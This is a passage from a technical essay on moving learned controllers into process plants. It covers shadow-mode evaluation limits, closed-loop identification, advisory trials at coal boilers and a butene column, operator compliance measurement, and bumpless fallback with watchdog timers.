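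Whether a plant's extra loss grows quadratically depends on how easily the plant recovers from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that some problems reach the quadratic growth. They also show that if a controller errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches *itself*, and the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most $u$ of extra loss, the total extra loss is at most $u\varepsilon T$. Many process units settle by themselves after a small upset, so $u$ may be small for them.

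Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study systems where actions vary continuously, like valve positions, and any disturbance fades exponentially fast. They construct worst cases in which a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth expert makes larger errors when running the system than it does on the expert's records, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's records, so whatever the copy learns, it destabilises one of them. When they simulated a hard case, sending no input did better in the long run than every learned policy they tried, because the system settled on its own. The same paper proves that plain copying works well if the expert's records are spread widely enough over the possible states, which steady plant records usually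 aren't.

Both lines of theory concern controllers that copy the incumbent. A plant usually buys a learned controller to do better than the incumbent, so its outputs have to differ from the incumbent's. The disagreement rate in the shadow log therefore includes both improvements and mistakes, and nobody can determine $\varepsilon$ from such a log.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train in rounds, gradually shifting control from the expert's policy to the learned one. Staged authority in a plant also transfers control gradually, although plant operators adopted it for other reasons. In both cases, the data begin to include states that the new controller caused.

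### Evidence from cars and robots

Process plants have published few comparisons of a controller's shadow record with its later performance. Researchers on self-driving cars have published more. They often run a planner on recorded drives, where its choices never affect the next camera image, and compare its planned path with the human driver's. They can then let the same planner drive in a simulator.

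*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) collected published results for 15 planners, eight of which had both open-loop scores from recorded drives and closed-loop scores from a simulator. Earlier work it cites found no reliable correlation between driving performance and the distance from the planned path to the human one. A more elaborate open-loop score, which grades each plan on measures such as collisions and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop scores. Some planners still ranked differently on the two, with very cautious planners ranking high on the recorded drives but losing points in the simulator for driving too slowly. The comparison covers only eight planners, and its closed-loop scores come from simulation, not real roads.

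For plants, the result suggests grading proposals by their predicted consequences rather than by how much they differ from what the operator did. The choice of consequence also matters, since the collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45.

Shadow data were enough in one case. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) calculates a gain for each group of robot tasks, which sets how strongly the robot's controller acts on the learned policy's commands. The researchers first calculated it by running the policy on recorded demonstrations without moving the robot, then again from five episodes per task in which the policy controlled the robot. The two values were within 0.05 of each other, and the success rates were about equal. However, the policy had learned from demonstrations and presumably stayed close to them, and the researchers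 were estimating only one number per group. Neither is true of a learned controller that is supposed to find new ways to run a column.

### Moves the incumbent never made

Statisticians have a method for judging a new policy from an old policy's records, called off-policy evaluation. Its basic form reweights the records:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_i \mid x_i)}\; r_i$$

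Here $r_i$ is the result of hour $i$, such as the money saved, and the fraction compares how likely the two policies were to choose the recorded move $u_i$ in state $x_i$. Suppose that when the trays are at 92 °C, the incumbent sets the steam to 10.0 tonnes an hour nine times out of ten and to 9.8 once in ten, while the learned controller would always choose 9.8. Each hour at 9.8 then gets a weight of ten, and the hours at 10.0 get a weight of zero. The average is correct, but it uses only a tenth of the data.

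If the incumbent is a fixed rule that always chooses 10.0, the records contain no hours at 9.8. Every weight is then zero, and the formula returns zero whether the learned controller would save a lot of money or flood the column. PID loops and most MPC systems are fixed rules in this sense, since the same inputs always give the same move. *DOLCE* (2025) states the general condition, called overlap, that the old policy must have had some chance of making every move the new one would make. Where overlap fails, the data contain no information about the outcome. A statistical certificate computed from the incumbent's records has the same limitation.

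*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that all existing estimators "fail drastically" when the old policy has no randomness. Its solution for recommendation systems uses the randomness in what users click, but a distillation column has no user clicks. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) instead uses records from other domains. For a plant, these might come from a sister unit that runs differently, if the two units are similar enough.

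Most of this work deals with single decisions, but a plant's controller makes a long series of them. Evaluating a sequence requires multiplying the weights of its decisions. If the incumbent makes the same move as the learned controller one time in ten, it matches four moves in a row only about once in 10,000 sequences, so years of records may hold only a handful of useful examples.

Human operators leave better records than fixed rules in one respect, because two shifts may run the same column differently, which provides some overlap. However, the shifts may have acted differently because one knew about something that no sensor recorded, in which case the comparison is between two different situations.

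### Cause and effect in records made under feedback

A model fitted to the plant's records could be used to predict what missing moves such as 9.8 would have done. However, those records are misleading because they come from a plant under control.

Operators raise the steam when cold feed cools the column. If the log does not include the feed temperature, it shows high steam next to cold trays, and a model fitted to it may predict that steam cools the column. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) describes the general problem, in which feedback links the measured inputs to the measured outputs through unmeasured disturbances. According to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), fitting a model directly to such records can fail to recover the true plant even with infinite data.

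Shadow-mode records sometimes cannot show how the plant would respond to different control actions. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) works through a simple case. Suppose the temperature deviation follows $y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t)$ plus noise, and the incumbent controller always uses $u(t) = -0.4\,y(t)$. Substituting gives $y(t+1) = (a - 0.4b)\,y(t)$ plus noise, so the records determine only the combination $a - 0.4b$. If the estimate is 0.7, every pair of $a$ and $b$ that gives 0.7 fits the records equally well.

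| Plant | $a$ | $b$ | Under the incumbent, $u=-0.4y$ | Under a stronger controller, $u=-1.6y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | Deviation × 0.7 each step | × 0.1, settles almost at once |
| B | 1.1 | 1.0 | × 0.7 | × −0.5, overshoots and settles |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | × 0.7 | × 1.3, grows without limit |

In plant C, the correction even works in the wrong direction. An engineer who knows that more steam heats the column can rule out plant C, so physical knowledge supplies part of what the data lack. Such knowledge is harder to apply to the twentieth input of a large unit. Models fitted to such records can also fail less noticeably, by learning to ignore the controller's moves altogether, as one cooling model did.

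The difficulty varies by plant. Shardt and Huang note in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification* that routine records can be enough to identify a plant if the delay is long or the sampling fast. In the plant with $K = 0.3$ and $K = 1.2$, the one-step delay separates a correction from the temperature that prompted it. An engineer who included the delay could therefore recover the true model from ordinary noisy operation, but leaving it out would produce a wrong model from the same data.

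### Replaying the log in a simulator

Shadow mode leaves the loop open, but a simulator can close it without affecting the plant. *A Needle in a Haystack* describes closing the loop as necessary for a reliable safety assessment, and its driving scheme closes it virtually. In a plant, engineers take a logged day, work out the disturbances that affected the column, and rerun the day in the simulator with the learned controller in control.

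For the example plant, 20 steps of replay with the correct model would reveal the growing swings. In a replay with a model that omits the delay, the learned controller would score better than the incumbent. Engineers calculate the disturbances as whatever the model fails to explain, so if they replay the day with the incumbent's own moves, the simulator reproduces it perfectly however wrong the model is. The comparison tests the simulator only if it uses moves the model has not seen.

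Varying the plant model helps more than refining it. Suppose the engineers don't know how many steps a correction takes to arrive. The incumbent in the example remains stable with a delay of up to four steps, while the learned controller becomes unstable at one. The engineers can see this difference without knowing the true delay, and can conclude that they need to measure the delay before going further.

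One advantage of replay over a live trial is that both controllers start from the same state. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses a real factory trial of a rule-based and a learned controller. The experimenters fixed the production mode and the heat demand, but the starting states still differed between runs, which made the results hard to compare.

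Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, recommend training a controller in closed-loop simulation and then letting it keep learning on the real plant to correct for differences between the two. The second step requires giving the controller authority over the plant, which a replay alone can't justify.

### Small deliberate test moves

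The surest way to learn the effect of a control move is to make it. Pelckmans shows that a plant like the ones in the last table becomes identifiable if the incumbent switches between two settings. If the incumbent had also run for a while with $u = -0.6y$, the deviation would have been multiplied at each step by 0.6 in plant A, 0.5 in plant B and 0.8 in plant C. An outside test signal can also make the plant identifiable.

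Shardt and Huang measured how much one such signal helps. They simulated a heated tank under PID control, with a true time constant of 200 seconds, and tried to estimate that constant from 5,000 seconds of data. They repeated this 100 times for each of several sampling rates. Without a setpoint change, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 90 seconds. One setpoint change halfway through the run cut it to about 5.5 seconds. The 90-second figure understates the spread, because they had already discarded every estimate above 400 seconds, and these occurred only in runs without a setpoint change. The tank was linear and simulated, so a real column would gain less.

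Shadow mode can help decide where to put the test moves. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing moves uniformly at random is the best design in the worst case when nothing is known about the policy under evaluation. It also notes that this would mean taking many undesirable actions. No plant manager would agree to that. But uniform randomness stops being the best choice once the designer has some information about the policy, and the shadow log contains such information. If the learned controller keeps proposing 9.8 where the incumbent writes 10.0, operators can try 9.8 at quiet times and record the result.

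These trials show the effect of one move, or a few in a row, from a state the incumbent controller produced. In the example plant, they reveal the delay, which is enough to calculate that $K = 1.2$ is unstable. If a plant's response changes with temperature or feed, a small step gives little information about how it responds ten degrees away.

### Handing over only some states

*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) proposes a way to train a reinforcement-learning agent on a real system while an existing controller takes most of the actions. The paper calls this shadow mode, but the software chooses at every step between the agent's action and the existing controller's. Because the agent sometimes controls the system, the method is closer to closed-loop authority over a limited set of states.

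They test two rules for choosing between the two actions. In the first, the agent also outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its action goes through when that number exceeds a threshold. In the second, a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action, known as the Q-value, and the software takes the action with the higher estimate. Both rules are meant to let the agent take over only where it is expected to do better.

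In the test, a point moved across a square towards a goal, usually with a wall inside the square. The existing controller heads straight for the goal and gets stuck if the wall is in the way. An agent trained alone, with a reward only for reaching the goal, learned nothing. When combined with the existing controller, the agent learned to take over mainly behind the wall. The combined policy beat the existing controller while using that controller's action in over 90 percent of steps.

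That result is attractive for a plant, where the existing controller is usually good and fails in a few known situations. But with the threshold rule and a reward only for arriving, the agent left everything to the existing controller until the researchers added a penalty for straying from that controller's actions. With the Q-value rule, the agent acted more often early in training because the estimates start out random, so on a plant it would have the most control when it had learned the least. Comparing Q-values also favours the agent's errors, since training steers the agent towards actions with high estimates, including those whose estimates are too high.

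Five training runs on a two-dimensional task do not support Gassert and Althoff's conclusion that their algorithm "can readily be deployed on a wide variety of systems". In that task, hitting the wall brings a two-point penalty and leaves the moving point where it was, whereas overheating changes the state of a column in a plant.

Dividing the states between the two controllers is still useful if engineers set the boundary themselves instead of having it learned. Suppose they let the learned controller in the example plant act only while the deviation is below 0.3, and return control to the incumbent as soon as it is larger. Starting from 0.1, the deviation passes 0.3 at step 12. The incumbent takes over and brings it back below 0.1 two steps later, even though the learned controller's last correction is still arriving at the time of the takeover. Twelve steps of closed-loop control with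 a working fallback are enough to expose the fault, which a year in shadow mode would have missed.

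## Coal boilers and a butene column: recommendations that operators carry out

In advisory mode, a learned controller's proposals can reach the plant for the first time, but only if an operator enters them by hand. Two of the better-documented cases are a system for coal-fired boilers in China and one for a German chemical company's distillation column. The developers of both claim savings, but these are hard to interpret because published accounts do not say how many of the recommendations operators carried out.

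### A boiler with a hundred adjustments

A coal-fired power station grinds coal to powder, blows it into a furnace with air, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. The coal and air enter through 20 to 48 openings, and the air valves at each must be set to keep one large fireball burning in the middle. Too little air leaves coal unburnt, and too much carries heat up the chimney. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) count 70 to 100 major control variables and write that most Chinese coal stations still depend heavily on their operators' experience. They estimate that raising combustion efficiency by 0.5 percent on a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

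The system, also called DeepThermal, is a reinforcement-learning policy built at JD Technology, a sister company of the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The developers trained it entirely on one to two years of a station's logs. They report more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables in general, but the system at the Langfang station uses more than 700 sensors and more than 70 control variables. They merged sensors that measure similar things and valves that move together, which left 100 to 170 measurements and 30 to 50 controls, recorded every 20 or 30 seconds. They left out older logs because equipment responds differently as it wears.

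They then fitted a simulator to the logs. It is a neural network with three linked blocks that follow the process from the coal mills to the furnace to the steam circuit. The simulator had smaller errors than four standard forecasting methods, but the published figures contain a mistake. Root-mean-square error can never be smaller than mean absolute error on the same predictions, yet it is for four of the five methods. If the developers forgot to take the square root, the ranking still stands. More seriously, the comparison only tests forecasts of a boiler that operators were running, not forecasts of the effects of moves they never made.

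The policy trains on real records and on short runs in the simulator. Its reward gives a weight of 0.8 to efficiency and 0.2 to lower emissions of nitrogen oxides, with penalties for breaking limits on load, furnace pressure and temperature. Two filters keep it from exploiting the simulator's errors. The software adds small random disturbances to the simulator's input and discards the simulated step if the output changes a lot. It also scores how common each combination of state and move is in the real records, and cuts the reward for rare ones:

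$$\hat r \leftarrow \frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,\max(0,\; l-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the score and $l$ is a threshold. With $\kappa = 5$, the value the developers used on standard test problems, a score 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward. The policy therefore learns to stay fairly close to what operators have done before.

The training keeps the penalties below a threshold only on average, and Bloor and colleagues consider this kind of constraint typically insufficient for engineering. This matters less while an operator reviews the policy's recommendations before carrying them out. The operator's screen shows the current and recommended value of each variable, and marks the recommendation red if the gap is large and yellow if it is medium. The layout copies the station's control screens. Operators can type in what the sensors do not measure, such as the coal's chemical properties, and the developers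 can retrain the policy every few months.

### What an hour at Nanning can support

The developers tested the system by having operators adjust the boiler according to its recommendations, and compared efficiency during the test with efficiency at the start.

| Station | Load | Length of test | Largest rise in efficiency, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52 |
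| Nanning | 290 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48 |
| Langfang, 17 July 2020 | 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 |
| Langfang, 18 July 2020 | 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 |
| Langfang, 22 July 2020 | 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 |

Efficiency rose in all six tests, but the largest rise over a starting value is nearly always positive, even if operators change nothing. Suppose the efficiency reading varies randomly around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and engineers take 12 independent readings after the first. The highest of the 12 will typically be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so the largest rise will average about 0.33 points. Zhan and colleagues do not report how much efficiency normally varies in an hour. If they started a test when the boiler was running below its usual efficiency, some of the rise could also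 be a return to normal.

The efficiency gain in the 200 MW test was probably more than noise, because the exhaust gas also cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C over that hour. By a common rule of thumb, a boiler gains about one point of efficiency for every 20 °C drop in exhaust temperature, so the cooling alone would account for roughly 0.4 of the 0.65 points.

The policy may not have caused the improvement. An operator who spends an hour trying to raise efficiency, perhaps with the developers in the room, may well succeed without a recommendation. The missing comparison is a *control period*, in which the same people try just as hard at the same load and with the same coal, but without the screen. If efficiency varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about 16 hours with the screen and 16 without would usually be enough to detect a true gain of 0.3 points. A station could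 collect those hours in a week or two.

The tests also provide little evidence about a whole year, in which the coal, the load and the condition of the equipment all change, so they don't support the estimate of 4,000 tons. The developers also had a commercial interest in the results. In *JD iCity to Digitalize One More Thermal Power Plant with AI*, a post on JD's corporate blog, Yang (2020) reports that JD won a contract at the Langfang station that December, five months after the tests, and credits the boiler system.

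Zhan and colleagues list two more stations using DeepThermal, Shanxi Xingneng and Huadian Xinzhou Guangyu. They report good results at all four stations but give no figures for these two. No published account appears to describe closed-loop control at any of the four. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) still relies on the original Nanning figures.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) did close a loop at a coal station, but for a much narrower task. Their paper, *基于深度强化学习的火电机组制粉系统自启停智能决策*, describes a reinforcement-learning system that decides when to start and stop coal mills, based on the load schedule from the grid. After simulation, they used it on the regularly used mills of a 1,000 MW unit. The abstract reports marked energy savings but gives no figure. Deciding when to start a mill is a far smaller job than setting dozens of air valves every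 half-minute, so this system provides little evidence about whether DeepThermal could run a boiler.

### A million simulated columns

Evonik Oxeno, a German business that makes chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, built its models mainly from physics. One of its products is 1-butene, which it separates from a mixture of very similar molecules by distillation, a process that takes a lot of steam. In *When the Plant Thinks Ahead*, a company article of November 2026, Evonik explains that such plants often run with a safety margin. For example, if the product must be 99.0 percent pure, operators might aim for 99.5 so that a change in the feed doesn't spoil it, and pay for the extra steam all day.

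The COMPAS project tries to reduce that margin. Engineers built a conventional simulation of the process, checked it against plant data, and ran it for more than a million operating scenarios. They then trained "grey-box" models on the results, which combine physical equations with machine learning and produce in seconds an answer that might take the full simulation hours. Because engineers can vary steam and feed independently in a simulation, the models avoid the confusion of cause and effect found in plant records. Their main weakness is that engineers could check the simulation only under conditions the plant has already experienced.

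The 1-butene operators have seen the models' recommendations on a dashboard since late 2024, and they decide what to enter. After the dashboard arrived, daily steam consumption was on average 6 percent lower and the product stayed within its specification, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing's summary of a study that Evonik researchers published in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026.

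An average over many days is better evidence than an hour at Nanning, but it is still a before-and-after comparison. Neither article gives the length of the two periods or says whether the researchers adjusted for the amount and composition of the feed. The articles also use different measures. Chemical Processing refers to *daily* steam and Evonik to *specific* steam, which normally means steam per tonne of product. If the column makes 5 percent less product, daily steam drops by roughly 5 percent even if the operators ignore the dashboard, while specific steam barely changes. Evonik also reports a fall in carbon dioxide emissions of more than 8.8 percent, without explaining why it is larger than the fall in steam, and hopes for savings of 9 to 18 percent in the long term.

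Energy prices also complicate the comparison, because expensive steam gives operators a reason to trim their margins with or without a dashboard. Evonik says the savings partly offset a recent sharp rise in prices. A fairer test would fit a formula for steam use to the days before late 2024, based on feed rate, feed composition and season, and compare later days with its predictions. It would also need a similar column without a dashboard to account for the price effect.

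In a joint press release, Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot in Singapore. Imubit, a Houston company that sells AI for process control, supplies models to help operators and engineers manage the life of a catalyst. The pilot includes work on performance baselines and methods of measurement, and the companies will consider any further step in a later review.

### Counting what operators carry out

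To measure compliance, a plant has to log the recommended value, the value in force when the recommendation appeared, and what the operator entered, with the time of each. The fraction of a recommendation that the operator carried out is

$$f = \frac{a-u_0}{r-u_0}$$

where $u_0$ is the old setpoint, $r$ the recommendation and $a$ the value the operator entered. If the steam is at 10.0 tonnes an hour, the screen shows 9.8 and the operator enters 9.9, then $f$ is 0.5.

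Suppose an operator receives ten recommendations of equal size, carries out four in full, makes half the recommended change on three, and ignores three. The operator followed 40 percent of the recommendations in full and 70 percent at least in part, and made 55 percent of the total recommended change. Anyone who reports only one of these figures needs to specify which.

The compliance rate also depends on how recommendations are counted. A screen that shows 70 variables and refreshes every 30 seconds displays 8,400 values an hour. If each of these counts as a new recommendation, an operator who enters 20 of them has a compliance rate of 0.2 percent. Counting episodes makes more sense. An episode starts when the gap between the current and the recommended value passes a threshold, and it ends when the gap closes or the recommendation changes. DeepThermal's yellow and red markings could serve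 as the threshold.

Operators would also make some of the recommended moves without the advice, and shadow-mode logs can be used to estimate how often. If operators make 30 percent of the proposed moves within ten minutes in shadow mode and 55 percent once they can see the recommendations, the advice changed what they did in only about 25 cases out of 100.

An overall compliance rate can hide large differences. Operators of a column might carry out 95 percent of small moves during steady operation but only 10 percent of large ones during an upset. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) treats compliance as a probability distribution, $P(a \mid r, x)$, the chance of each action $a$ given the recommendation $r$ and the system state $x$. Its examples include drivers and household thermostats.

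Published compliance rates for process plants are scarce. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment comparing control-room operators with and without an AI recommendation system. Its initial findings are favourable, and it has a control group, which DeepThermal and COMPAS lacked, but a difference between the groups would not show how much of the advice operators followed. Better data come from outside the process industries. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a field study in the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, where software recommends a box size for each order. When the researchers changed the recommendations that packers were more likely than not to overrule, non-compliance fell by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

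### Why advice goes half-followed

Entering recommendations takes work, as Google's data-centre operators complained. When a boiler screen lists 70 of them, an operator may reasonably enter only the five largest.

Operators may also ignore recommendations because they distrust them. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Malikopoulos, 2023) summarizes research showing that people tend to follow advice that fits their own expertise and ignore advice that contradicts it. This is a problem for a plant, because advice that matches what the operators would have done anyway has little value. Operators may also have good reason to refuse, for instance if they know that a valve is sticking and the software has no data showing it.

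During an upset, the operator is busy with alarms, so advice is most likely to go unread when the plant is in an unusual state. The operator's targets can also conflict with the software's. The software may be minimizing steam, while the operator has to answer for an off-specification batch and gets no credit for lowering costs. The operator will therefore sensibly keep part of the margin that COMPAS is meant to remove.

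Partial following can do more harm than ignoring the advice altogether, because many recommendations only work as a set. In an invented example, a policy recommends cutting the total air to a furnace and opening the air valves at four burners that would otherwise run short. The complete set raises efficiency by 0.5 points. The air cut alone lowers it by 0.4, because coal goes unburnt at those burners. A much smaller air cut, which needs no valve changes, gains 0.15. If operators who cut the air also open the valves with probability $p$, the full recommendation gains on average

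$$0.5p - 0.4(1-p) = 0.9p - 0.4,$$

which is more than 0.15 only if $p$ is above about 0.61. Below that, the smaller cut is the better advice, even though the full set is the better decision. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* recommends adjusting advice in this way to the compliance that a system can expect, and does not treat higher compliance as a goal in itself. It also describes work by Bastani and colleagues, who assumed that people adopt small changes to their current practice more readily and tested such tips in a controlled experiment.

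Tailoring the advice to the operators has a drawback if the plant plans to close the loop later. The software shows only the smaller cut, so the plant gains no experience with the full set of moves the controller would make if it could write the values itself.

### Where a good result comes from

If a plant uses its compliance log to compare the hours when operators followed the advice with the hours when they didn't, useless advice can appear to help. Suppose, again in an invented case, that the advice has no effect, and the boiler runs at 93.8 percent efficiency in 70 calm hours and 93.0 percent in 30 disturbed ones. If operators follow the advice in 60 of the calm hours and 5 of the disturbed ones, average efficiency is about 0.5 percentage points higher in the hours when they follow it, because a larger share of those hours are calm.

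| | Calm hours | Disturbed hours | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 60 | 5 | 93.74% |
| Advice ignored | 10 | 25 | 93.23% |

Operators had time to follow advice when the boiler was already running well, so the hours when they followed it look 0.51 points better. That difference is about as large as the gains at Nanning.

The bias can also make the software look worse than it is. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for operators of air separation plants, which gives advice only when the trainee asks for it. People tend to ask when they are in trouble, so the advised hours would look worse than the others. The system can also take over the controls at the trainee's request. In one run, a key analyser reading kept rising after the takeover, because the process responds slowly, and later returned to normal. Anyone who ended the comparison too early would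 have blamed the software for the effects of the trainee's moves.

Even a real improvement in a plant where a controller advises the operators can have several causes. The advice may be good, or it may be mixed and the operators may be filtering out the bad part. Seeing the advice on a screen may also make operators pay closer attention to steam. These causes would have very different consequences once the loop is closed.

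| Source of the gain | What happens to it in closed loop | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | It remains, and may grow because moves come sooner | Screen with recommendations against a screen showing only current efficiency |
| Operators' filtering | It shrinks or becomes a loss, because the bad moves now reach the plant | Engineers' review of each rejected recommendation, with replay in a simulator |
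| Closer attention | It fades if operators turn to other work | Screen showing only current efficiency against the ordinary screens |

When operators filter a controller's recommendations, a trial can go well even if the controller would do harm in closed loop. Suppose that of 100 recommendations, 90 would each save a tonne of steam, and 10 would each spoil a batch and use 20 tonnes to redistil it. Operators carry out 70 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones, for a net saving of 30 tonnes. Compliance is 72 percent and the trial looks like a success. A controller that carried out all 100 would waste a net 110 tonnes.

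A plant can remove the selection bias by showing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, then comparing all the shifts that had them with all those that did not, whatever the operators did. This measures the effect of installing the screen. Estimating the effect of full compliance is riskier. Suppose steam use is 1.2 percent lower on shifts with the screen, where operators make 55 percent of the recommended moves, and that on the other shifts they make 30 percent of the moves the system would have recommended. Dividing 1.2 by the difference, 0.25, suggests a saving of 4.8 percent from carrying out every move. This estimate assumes that the screen saves steam only through the recommended moves, and that the rejected recommendations were as good as the accepted ones. The first assumption fails if the screen also saves steam by making operators more attentive, and the second fails if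 competent operators reject the worse recommendations.

### The same advice without the operator

Operators choose which recommended moves to make, and they also change the timing and size of those moves. The changes in timing and size alone can make an unstable controller look good. In the earlier two-controller example, each correction arrived one step late, and the learned controller, $u = -1.2x$, made the temperature swing more and more widely. The next table shows the same controller recommending moves that an operator carries out.

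| How its corrections reach the plant | Effect on a deviation from target |
|---|---|
| In full at every step (closed loop) | Swings grow by a factor of 1.095 per step |
| Operator enters half of each correction, at every step | Swings shrink by a factor of 0.77 per step |
| Operator enters the full correction every fifth step | Each entry leaves a fifth of the deviation, on the other side of the target |

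In the last row, a deviation of 0.1 falls below 0.001 after three entries. Each correction takes full effect before the operator next looks at the screen, so the controller never repeats one that is still pending. A six-month advisory trial with such operators would produce an excellent record even if they accepted every recommendation, but the plant would begin to oscillate within minutes of closing the loop.

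Operators' compliance also affects retraining. DeepThermal's developers can retrain it on recent logs, which by then include the operators' responses to its advice. The logs contain the results of moves that operators accepted but no examples of moves they always refused, so retraining may give the policy new information only about the accepted moves.

Accepted recommendations still provide records of moves the incumbent never made, which shadow mode cannot. Engineers can use these records to check the simulator, provided the log shows which moves came from the advice and how long operators took to enter each one.

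According to Chemical Processing, Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the COMPAS results to its plant control systems. The most useful entries in a dashboard's log for that step are the recommendations that operators declined, because a closed loop would carry those out too. Some will have been sound but too much trouble to enter. For the others, engineers need to find out what the operators knew and add it to the model or the limits before the software starts writing setpoints.

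## Handing control back: output tracking, watchdogs and fallback modes

Once a learned controller writes setpoints directly, there must be a way to remove its control, sometimes within seconds and with nobody watching the screen. This requires a mechanism to detect when the controller should stop, and a fallback that can take over without abruptly disturbing the plant and run it from whatever state the controller left it in.

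### Taking over without a jump

Suppose a learned controller moves a steam valve directly, and the PI loop that used to move it (a PID loop without the derivative term) sits idle. The loop's output is

$$u = K_p\,e + I$$

where $I$ is the integral term, the part of the output that builds up over time. The gain $K_p$ is 1.5, the error is 2 percent of the instrument's range, and the learned controller has left the valve 62 percent open. The error contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 points, so the loop can resume at 62 percent only if its integral term is 59. With *output tracking*, the idle loop reads the live valve position at every cycle and resets its integral term to match:

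$$I = u_{\text{live}} - K_p\,e = 62 - 3 = 59$$

The next table compares that with two ways of getting it wrong. In both, the integral term was 45 when the loop last ran. In the last row, the loop adds 0.5 points a minute while the error stays at 2 percent.

| What the idle loop does | Integral term at handover | Valve after handover | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the live output | 59% | 62% | None |
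| Keeps its old integral term | 45% | 48% | 14 points down |
| Goes on integrating for two hours | 105% | 100%, fully open | 38 points up |

The last row shows *integral windup*. Microchip's *Integral Windup* describes the usual cause, in which the output has reached its limit but the integral term keeps growing, and the controller then overcompensates until the term returns to normal. An idle loop can wind up too, because its output has no effect on the error. Here the learned controller deliberately holds the temperature slightly below the old target, so the error never goes away. If the temperature then overshot by 2 percent, the valve would need 80 minutes to return to 62 percent.

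Commercial control systems have tracking built in. According to Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, the PID instruction calculates the integral term that makes its output match the live value, or adjusts the bias if the loop has no integral action. Engineers still have to connect the right signal, because the idle loop will track the wrong value if the learned controller writes to the valve by a route the loop does not read.

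A transfer can be bumpless and still disturb the plant. After the handover at 62 percent, the error is still 2 percent, so the valve starts opening by half a percentage point a minute and the column moves back towards the old setpoint. Caro, in *PID Bumpless changeover*, distinguishes two conventions for a loop that returns to automatic control. One resets the setpoint to the present measurement, which removes the error and leaves the process where it is. The other keeps the old setpoint and lets the process settle towards it.

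Most learned controllers write setpoints, so the base-layer loop keeps running and the jump can only come from a change in its setpoint. In the earlier heater example, the operator's setpoint is 360 °C and the controller has moved the live setpoint to 364. If fallback restores 360 in one step and the loop's gain is 1.5 points of fuel valve per degree, the valve immediately closes by 6 points. Making the operator's setpoint track the live one avoids this, but the clamp is centred on the operator's setpoint, so its band would shift at every handover. The clamp's centre therefore needs its own stored value, which tracking does not change.

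The learned controller also has to start smoothly when it gets control. For this it needs the setpoint actually in force. *Parameter description*, from a Samson valve positioner manual, lists a value that the device returns to the computer for this purpose. A policy that outputs a *change* in setpoint starts from the live value automatically. One that outputs an absolute setpoint has no integral term to reset, so its first output could be anywhere inside the clamp, and the DCS has to ramp the setpoint towards it.

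Engineers also need to check the ramp. Emerson's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus Blocks Manual* describes an output block in which a rate limit of zero means no limit. It describes rate limiting only for setpoints that an operator enters, so the same setting may not slow down setpoints from a computer.

### The heartbeat and the timer

Because a crashed computer cannot send an alarm, the DCS usually monitors the learned controller through a *heartbeat*. The controller adds one to a counter in the DCS each time it completes a calculation, and a watchdog timer in the DCS restarts whenever the counter changes. If the timer runs out, the DCS removes the controller's authority.

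Control vendors often build the timer into the loop itself. Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure* describes a loop that takes its setpoint from a computer. If the computer does not renew the setpoint within a set time, the loop marks it as bad and drops to another mode, a response engineers call *mode shedding*. A reply in *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a thread on Emerson's user forum, describes shedding when the value has not *changed* within the set time. If the timer literally works that way, a healthy controller that holds 360.0 °C for an hour would lose its authority. If rewriting the same number counts as renewal, a communication program could keep sending the last setpoint long after the optimiser behind it has frozen. A separate counter that advances only when a calculation finishes avoids both problems.

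A short watchdog timeout can cause false trips, while a long one delays the trip after a real failure. If a controller runs once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and each cycle has an independent 1 percent chance of failing to deliver its signal, the watchdog will miss about 14 signals a day on average.

| Missed cycles before removal | False trips | Longest wait after a real failure |
|---|---|---|
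| 1 | About 14 a day | About 1 minute |
| 2 | About one a week | About 2 minutes |
| 3 | About one in two years | About 3 minutes |

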